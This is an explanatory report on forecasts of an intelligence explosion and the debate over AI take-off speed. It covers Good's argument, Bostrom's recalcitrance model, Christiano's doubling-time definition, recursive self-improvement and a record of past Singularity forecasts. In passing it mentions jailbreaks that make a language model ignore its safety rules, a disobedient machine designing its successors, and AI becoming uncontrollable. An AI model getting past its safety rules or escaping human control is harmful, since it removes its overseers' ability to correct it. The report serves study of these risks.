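# Forecasts of an intelligence explosion and the debate over the speed of AI take-off

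## What an intelligence explosion is and how take-off speed is measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that take over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less. Take-off is the transition from AI that roughly matches humans to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Forecasters disagree about whether an explosion will happen, and those who expect one disagree about whether take-off would last days, months or decades.

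Part of the dispute over take-off speed is about definitions. Two people who picture the same sequence of events can disagree about whether it is fast because they are timing different things.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he argued, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that people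 so seldom raised this point outside science fiction.

The explosion does not depend on the proviso that the machine be docile, because a disobedient machine could design successors just as well as an obedient one. Docility does affect whether people can safely stop inventing.

Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

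Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gives a more everyday version. Good imagines people building a machine with the mental potential of a small lizard, then one with the potential of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which compares the speed with past progress but doesn't give a rate. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

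A machine that surpasses everyone at everything intellectual is, by definition, also better at designing machines. The weak step in Good's argument is the one from better machines to an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) focus on this step in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if some scarce input holds the process up. Good's argument doesn't specify how hard the second improvement is compared with the first, so it cannot establish how fast the improvements would come.

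### The feedback loop

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the loop with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Its employees search the web too, so they get a little more done, and the next improvement comes a little sooner. But searching fills perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so they save only 0.05% of their time, too little to notice. Now suppose Google's products also organised the employees' thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, and all of them improved by 10%. The staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and the loop would start to matter. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement is driven mainly by its own actions.

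In AI, the feedback loop runs through research labour. Chan and colleagues describe better AI systems as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Similar loops already exist in other technologies, such as computer chips, where better chips power better tools for designing chips. The AI loop may differ in how much of the work passes through it. Each gain would feed back in full if AI systems did 100% of AI research, but only slightly if they did 5%, as with Google's search engine.

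Progress in AI need not accelerate even if AI systems do all the research that improves them. If each 10% gain in their research productivity makes the next gain 20% harder to find, progress slows despite the feedback. Growth models compare how fast productivity and difficulty rise, and much of the quantitative debate is about which rises faster.

### Four questions about a take-off

People often argue about "take-off speed" as if it were a single quantity. At least four separate questions hide in the phrase.

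A forecast of when take-off starts (a date forecast) is independent of any forecast of its speed. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bostrom thought nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. Yet he expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker, and described one scenario in which it takes weeks or hours. Good gave a date for his machine (before the end of the twentieth century) but no duration for what would follow. His missed date is therefore no evidence against a fast take-off, and the arrival of human-level AI on somebody's predicted date would not show that the same person was right about speed.

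Strictly speaking, take-off speed is how long take-off lasts, which determines how much time people have to respond. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Developers now find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. They can keep doing this in a slow take-off, but in a fast one they might have to fix every vulnerability before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely.

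Take-off can also be continuous, with each system only slightly better than the one before, or discontinuous, with sudden jumps. A continuous take-off can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is barely higher than the points a millimetre away. A LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, argues that a smooth take-off may well take less calendar time than one in which nobody applies AI to AI research until near the end, because AI contributes to AI development throughout. The argument is plausible, though its author holds it only weakly, and it shows why "slow" is a poor synonym for "smooth". Older usage was clearer on this point. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* distinguishes "hard" from "soft" take-offs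 only by speed.

The last question is where take-off happens. A single project might leave the rest of the world behind, or many firms might advance more or less together while the whole economy accelerates. The first scenario is often called "foom", a term from the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for whom fast take-off looks like a breakthrough within a small group, and slow take-off looks like a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Here too, the terms combine separate questions, since they describe the shape and location of take-off but not its duration.

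### Durations and doublings

Bostrom's classes measure duration alone. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence.

| Bostrom's class | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months to years |
| Slow | Decades to centuries |

The scale has a gap, since a take-off of three weeks belongs to no class. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed way to tell when a take-off starts or ends. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a take-off has occurred are generally ambiguous.

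Christiano's 2018 definition uses world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, so it doesn't require recognising human-level AI. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, take-off is fast. A slow take-off should also show an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

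Even a "slow" take-off would be much faster than ordinary economic growth. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two definitions can diverge. Suppose people produce 100 units of output in year 0 and 3% more each year, while AI systems produce 1.4 units in year 0 and triple their output every year. The tripling rate comes from another LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. World output is the sum of the two.

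| Year | Output by people | Output by AI | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Throughout this period, AI systems remain worse than people at some kinds of work, including original research. On a Monday just after the end of year 5, one laboratory's system matches people at research too. It starts improving its own software, and by Thursday it far surpasses every human expert.

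This take-off is fast on Bostrom's scale because it lasts three days. It is slow by Christiano's definition because world output more than doubled over the four years to year 4, before it first doubled within a single year. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes much the same scenario, in which a soft take-off turns hard once AI passes a threshold near human level.

A take-off can also be faster by Christiano's definition than by Bostrom's. An AI might take three years to go from human level to superintelligence inside one company, with no visible effect on the economy until the company releases it and world output doubles within a year. Bostrom would call this take-off moderate, and Christiano would call it fast.

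Tom Davidson, a researcher who models take-off, measures it from the point where AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to the point where it can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that he predicted this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Bostrom's measure starts roughly where Davidson's ends, so a forecast of three years by Davidson's measure and one of a few days by Bostrom's could both be correct.

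### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed even more. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, had in mind a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Whitfill and Cunningham find that people generally agree the term involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. People disagree about how much feedback is enough. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic applies the term only when an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

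Whether recursive self-improvement is already under way in 2026 depends on which of these definitions one uses. Under the loosest definition it is, because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Anthropic said of full autonomy in June, "We are not there yet." Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration in September and found the feedback still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" version, which is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

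Neither full autonomy in AI research nor accelerating progress guarantees the other. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow if good ideas ran out faster than its AI systems improved. Progress could also accelerate for a while with people still choosing the research directions.

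In the strict sense, used by Cunningham and colleagues, an intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This can happen in a mathematical model but not in real hardware, so the LessWrong Wiki describes a process that runs only "until some limit is reached". Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely. If AI made ten years' worth of progress in two months and then levelled off, they would call that an intelligence explosion, although it would not meet the strict definition.

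From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. "Mathematical singularity" means growth to infinity in finite time. "Recursive self-improvement" means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term does not imply any particular speed. "Fast", "moderate" and "slow" refer to Bostrom's durations unless another author is named.

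## Early Singularity forecasts and how they have fared

Since the early 1960s, forecasters have predicted dates for the Singularity, the expected turning point at which machine intelligence transforms the human condition. Most estimated the computing power of the human brain, then extended the trend of falling computer prices to find when a machine with that much power would be affordable.

### Pricing a brain

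In 1962 Good estimated the cost of a machine from its components, without a price trend to draw on. He based its scale on the cerebral cortex, which has some 10 billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each. He added that he might have overestimated, since electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. He guessed a date of 1978, "for what it is worth". By 1965 he thought only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he allowed a few decades.

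In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) compared what brains and computers do instead of counting their parts. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

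As a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That figure fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that fraction plausible, but he had no independent reason for choosing it.

Moravec then used data from 150 machines to plot how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. Extended forward, the curve reached 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. He assumed that intelligent software would follow, because robot vision, text recognition and speech recognition had all improved as researchers got faster machines. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had argued instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

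Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recorded how his own expectations had moved.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
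| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His date slipped by more than 40 years as two of his assumptions changed. His estimate of the computing power needed rose only a hundredfold, while the price he thought anyone would pay for it fell much further, from billions of dollars to $1,000. The date hardly moved after the mid-1980s, so it did not keep receding as AI forecasts are often said to do.

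Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he relied mainly on the hardware trend when he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, so he gave dates to make his forecast easier to check, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

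That window was narrow considering how little anyone knew about the brain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought hardware might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in 15 years and the second in 50. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, and Vinge agreed. He kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Bostrom also reasoned from hardware in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and expected superhuman AI in the first third of this century.

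### Solomonoff's halving times

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, asked what would happen once machines could do the research that makes computers cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple version of his argument. Moore's law is the tendency of computing power to double at regular intervals. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, and the first doubling takes them two years. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

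2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until year four equals the length of the doubling just completed. The total therefore approaches four years without reaching it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before then. This is a mathematical singularity, and it arises even though the researchers get faster without getting smarter.

The example needs several assumptions:

- AI does all the research behind better chips.
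- Researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast, without waiting for experiments or factories.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of research. In practice, chip progress has needed more and more researchers.
- There is always enough money for the next generation of chips.
- Chips never reach a physical limit.
- The time needed to make and install new chips shrinks towards zero.

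Relaxing just the last assumption removes the singularity. If a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but every later one takes three months. Computing power then grows 16-fold a year and never becomes infinite.

Ord credits Moravec with showing that a quadratic speed-up in the chips is enough, so they don't have to improve exponentially. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first and the third is nine times as fast, the waiting times of 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on add up to about 3.3 years. If later generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the total grows without limit.

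Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slower version, in which the cost of computing halves every four years at first. He wrote two equations:

dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and A is a constant that sets the initial four-year halving time. Spending adds artificial researchers, and a larger research community makes later ones cheaper.

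To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines, roughly matching the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion then and $100 million in 2025. If people spent $10 million a year from 2025, c would reach infinity in about 11 years, or around 2036. Cutting annual spending from $100 million to $1 million lengthens the wait only from 4.6 years to 21.5, so the model is not very sensitive to budgets.

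Solomonoff thought the equations would break down as they neared infinity, but that the research community would first grow at least a hundredfold. His timetable depended on a general theory of problem solving as well as on hardware, and he thought the theory might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. His intervals add up to a date between 2022 and 2076 for AI far more capable than the computer science community.

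### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress speeds up exponentially because evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to build the next. In his account, success also attracts more resources, which makes the exponential rate itself rise. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

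He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the twenty-first century brings 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000, years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

One of his charts plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows this speed doubling every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001. Moravec's chart of 150 machines bends upwards similarly.

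Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are for 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes his claim that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he based the later date on a calculation that, by the mid-2040s, a year's spending on computers would buy about a billion times the computing power of all human brains. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

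The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that this kind of acceleration soon becomes absurd. If progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, the fifteenth doubling takes about eight hours. His arithmetic is right, but he attributes this to exponential growth, and growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes half as long as the last. Like Solomonoff's series, it reaches infinity in finite time, here after 28 years. If the rate of progress simply doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' worth of progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil said that growth rates would stay finite.

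His other evidence is a list of milestones, separated by ever shorter gaps, that runs from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion, early humans and the wheel to the World Wide Web. It has a worse problem, which is that people remember recent events in more detail and so count more milestones in recent history. If somebody picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on, each gap is a tenth of the one before, whatever the events are, and the series converges on the present. Someone drawing up such a list in 1900 could have ended it with the telephone and found a singularity due in 1900. The computing charts are much better evidence, because people can measure speed per dollar.

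### Three schools that share a word

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing three different theories into "Singularity paste". He distinguished a modest core claim from a strong claim in each theory, and argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive.

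The core claim of Vinge's *event horizon* view of the Singularity is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind. The strong version is that predicting what such minds would do requires being at least as smart as they are, just as predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess at its level.

The *intelligence explosion* school of Good and Yudkowsky centers on a feedback loop between intelligence and the technology that improves it. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

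The schools disagree about what happens after the first smarter-than-human machine. Someone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099 expects progress to continue along the same curve. A strong believer in the intelligence explosion expects progress to depart from that curve, because the researchers would then think at the speed of transistors. A strong believer in the event horizon declines to forecast 2099 at all. All three can still use the same hardware trend to forecast the period before that machine arrives, as Vinge did.

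### The Singularitarians

Singularitarians expected the Singularity and thought people should deliberately bring it about or steer it. Yudkowsky was the movement's leading theorist, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superhuman AI. Kurzweil also adopted the label, in a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", but he thought the general advance of technology would produce the Singularity without a special project.

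The institute's early plan was to build Yudkowsky's "seed AI". Its programmers would only have to write a program that was simpler than a human-level mind but could improve its own code. The improved version would be a better programmer and could make larger improvements, until it no longer needed human help.

Solomonoff had already described two programs that failed to improve themselves. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, did not improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat could not get his program Eurisko to devise good rules for itself. The institute never built a working seed AI either. Yudkowsky soon came to think that the central problem was the goals such a machine would have, and the institute turned towards AI safety. The systems that now help with AI research are large neural networks trained on data. They write code and run experiments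 for their successors, which is a looser form of self-improvement than the seed AI plan required.

### The record up to December 2026

| Forecast | Expected date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Solomonoff, 1985: AI far beyond the computer science community | 2022–2076 | Open |
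| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: the brain's computing power for about $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly met for speed, not for memory |
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?*: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001: the end of Moore's law | By 2019 | Failed, though the pace has slowed |
| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything a person can | By 2029 | Open |
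| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

The open forecasts look far more plausible than they did ten years ago. AI systems can now do original research in mathematics, for example. Still, nobody has shown a system that far exceeds the best people in almost every field, and four years remain in Vinge's window.

Moravec's hardware forecast is the easiest to check. Graphics cards that cost around $1,000 can now do on the order of 100 trillion low-precision calculations a second, which matches his figure for the brain if one calculation counts as one instruction. But he also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, which is thousands of times the working memory of a $1,000 computer.

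Moravec was more clearly wrong about who would build human-level AI. In 1998 he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. AI companies now train their models on far more expensive machines. He also noted in the same essay that a trained program can be copied to any number of computers, which is what makes the expense worthwhile.

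The same hardware figures count against Kurzweil's prediction that the growth rate would rise. High-end desktop computers managed about 1,000 MIPS in 1999. A rise to 100 million MIPS is about 17 doublings in 27 years, or one about every 20 months. At his 2001 rate there would have been 27 doublings, and he expected the rate to increase. Computing did keep getting cheaper exponentially, but the exponential growth in the rate itself did not last.

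How much a wrong date undermines a forecast depends on how the forecaster derived it. Good's two misses discredit his method of estimating the cost of an intelligent machine, but not his feedback loop. He assumed that people could educate a large brain-like network much as they educate a child, and in 1978 nobody knew how to train one. Kurzweil derived his dates and his mechanism from the same growth curves, so when growth falls below a curve, it weakens both.

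Vinge also imagined that the first superhuman machine might transform the world within a month or two, or even a day or two. Nobody can test that forecast until such a machine exists.

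## Arguments from first principles for sudden and gradual take-off

Nobody has yet watched a machine improve itself to superintelligence, so much of the dispute over speed rests on general arguments about how hard intelligence is to improve. Bostrom put the matter into a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

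### Constant and falling recalcitrance

As long as people do all the research, optimisation power depends on their number and skill. Once the system helps to improve itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and the speed of take-off depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Suppose people always supply one unit of effort and the system supplies I units, where I is its intelligence and equals 1 at the start. Then

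dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R

where R is recalcitrance, also 1 at the start, and a sets the time scale. Bostrom assumed that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, with recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Keeping the same value of a and changing only the behaviour of R gives very different futures:

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Eventual growth |
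|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | Infinite at 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years | Exponential |
| Rises in step with I | 15 months | About 2,100 years | Linear |

After one doubling, the three cases are less than eight months apart, so someone watching the start of a take-off would learn little about how far it would go. The top row also assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. A fixed minimum delay, as in Ord's example of researchers improving their own chips, would prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time.

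Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each extra unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) rejects both the assumption that intelligence grew as fast as hardware capacity and the assumption that effort was constant. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Keeping Moore's law going also took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

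The second correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more effort than the last. Suppose AI systems running on the chips do all the chip research. Each doubling of computing power could then double the workforce, and the next doubling would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long as the previous one. Progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. To rule this out, Thorstad needs the first correction, that extra computing power adds much less than proportionally to research ability.

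### The case for a sudden take-off

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over take-off in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in a live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and Hanson thought this very unlikely. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted each side to draw its return curve and say which versions historical evidence had already ruled out.

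His main historical evidence is a comparison of humans and chimpanzees. The two species share most of their genes and have similar brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If such a small change in design made such a large difference, another small change might make a machine far more capable than us.

Another argument comes from the fossil record. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging a brain once the burden of feeding more tissue outweighs the benefit. Hominid brains kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. But the burden may have fallen instead, for example because cooking made food easier to digest. The benefit is also measured in reproductive success, which is very different from skill at designing minds.

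Christiano answers, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, that evolution was not optimising for the abilities that set humans apart. It selected chimpanzees for success in chimpanzee life, which has little to do with science or technology. Large, easy gains in those abilities therefore remained available until selection began to favour them. AI companies try to make every model useful, so they should make such gains as they go. This is a good answer if companies can train directly for the abilities that matter. If they train for something else, such as predicting text, and research ability comes as a by-product, their position is more like evolution's.

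Another argument for a sudden take-off is based on unused hardware. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion, cites Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg for the idea of a "hardware overhang". If somebody discovered how to write a human-level program when the world's computers could already run a million copies, the artificial workforce would go from nothing to a million almost at once. If the discovery came when the largest supercomputer could run only one copy, the workforce could grow only as fast as people built new machines. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that any overhang is a one-off gain and that AI has probably already used it up.

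Digital researchers could also think faster than people. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast while their computers run at the same speed as before. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would spend so much time waiting for experiments. That would still fit ten years of progress into about ten weeks.

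Copying is more contentious. One of Davidson's co-authors on *Rebooting the singularity* defends it with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. A company that hires ever more engineers has to accept less able ones, whereas a company that duplicates Ava does not. In the comments on the paper, a critic replies that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". As an example of how poorly minds can combine, Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid more easily than shared blind spots.

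The most extreme possibility is that a single software insight takes AI straight to superintelligence. Bostrom raises this possibility, and Thorstad objects that Bostrom offers no evidence that it is likely. Yudkowsky's closest example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed the best human players in three days. But Go has exact rules, and every game ends with a clear result that costs almost nothing to obtain, while AI research needs slow and expensive experiments. An earlier version of AlphaGo had also already beaten the world's best players.

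### The case for a gradual take-off

Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, and that few insights are large enough to matter much on their own. Different firms make these innovations, then sell, share or copy them. A project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind those that traded, so the leaders would stay close together.

Hanson tested the idea of a runaway project against the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. His laboratory anticipated much of modern computing but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was "insufficiently recursive", because better text editing sped up only a small part of the engineers' work and did not change their brains. That explains Engelbart's case well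 enough, but it also means that Yudkowsky's own scenario cannot begin until AI does most of the research.

Whether AI projects would trade depends on which kind of improvement helps them most. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's relation to projects that can divide their effort between improving themselves and trading. If a project gains most from improvements that are useless to anyone else, its growth resembles Yudkowsky's scenario. Hanson's expectation requires the gains from trade to stay large.

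Christiano (2018) made a simpler argument for gradual take-off in *Takeoff speeds*. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast as it would with the better AI. The upheaval should therefore start before the most powerful systems arrive.

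The first step is hard to deny in a field where many well-funded groups compete. The second can fail if there is a threshold. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to slightly fewer than one further neutron on average, and grows if it leads to slightly more. A slightly worse reactor did come first, but it did nothing dramatic.

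Fermi's reactor also shows that growth can be slow even after a process crosses its threshold. Each neutron led to about 1.0006 others, and because some of them emerged only after a delay, the reaction took around two minutes to double, which gave the team time to shut it down. An AI feedback loop that passed its threshold would likewise grow slowly at first if each cycle took months.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as the successor on the gradualist side to Hanson, who had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Christiano thought sudden jumps mostly happen in neglected fields, and that heavy investment would smooth out progress in AI. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late. On that view, world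 output might not double in any four-year period before AI became uncontrollable, even if its abilities had risen smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets because they expected similar things in the near term. They did differ on how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The result is mild evidence, favouring Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one. It also concerns how fast mathematical ability improved, which can happen rapidly without a jump.

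### Continuous but quick

The system in the top row of the recalcitrance table grows a thousandfold in a year and a half without ever jumping. A middle view accepts Christiano's sequence of slightly better systems and adds a feedback loop strong enough to produce them all in months or a few years. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position. It calls the most extreme take-offs "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could, in a short time, change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

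The middle view requires weaker assumptions than a take-off lasting days. It assumes that recalcitrance stays manageable for perhaps a few doublings and that AI does most of the research. It doesn't require anyone to discover a decisive insight or one project to get ahead of all the others. Christiano's position is close to this view, since his "slow" take-off still ends with world output doubling in a year.

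### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument so that critics have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
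2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step of his argument assumes that there are no "defeaters", such as disasters, shortages and decisions not to build such systems. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so even a take-off that Bostrom would call slow could fit his conclusion.

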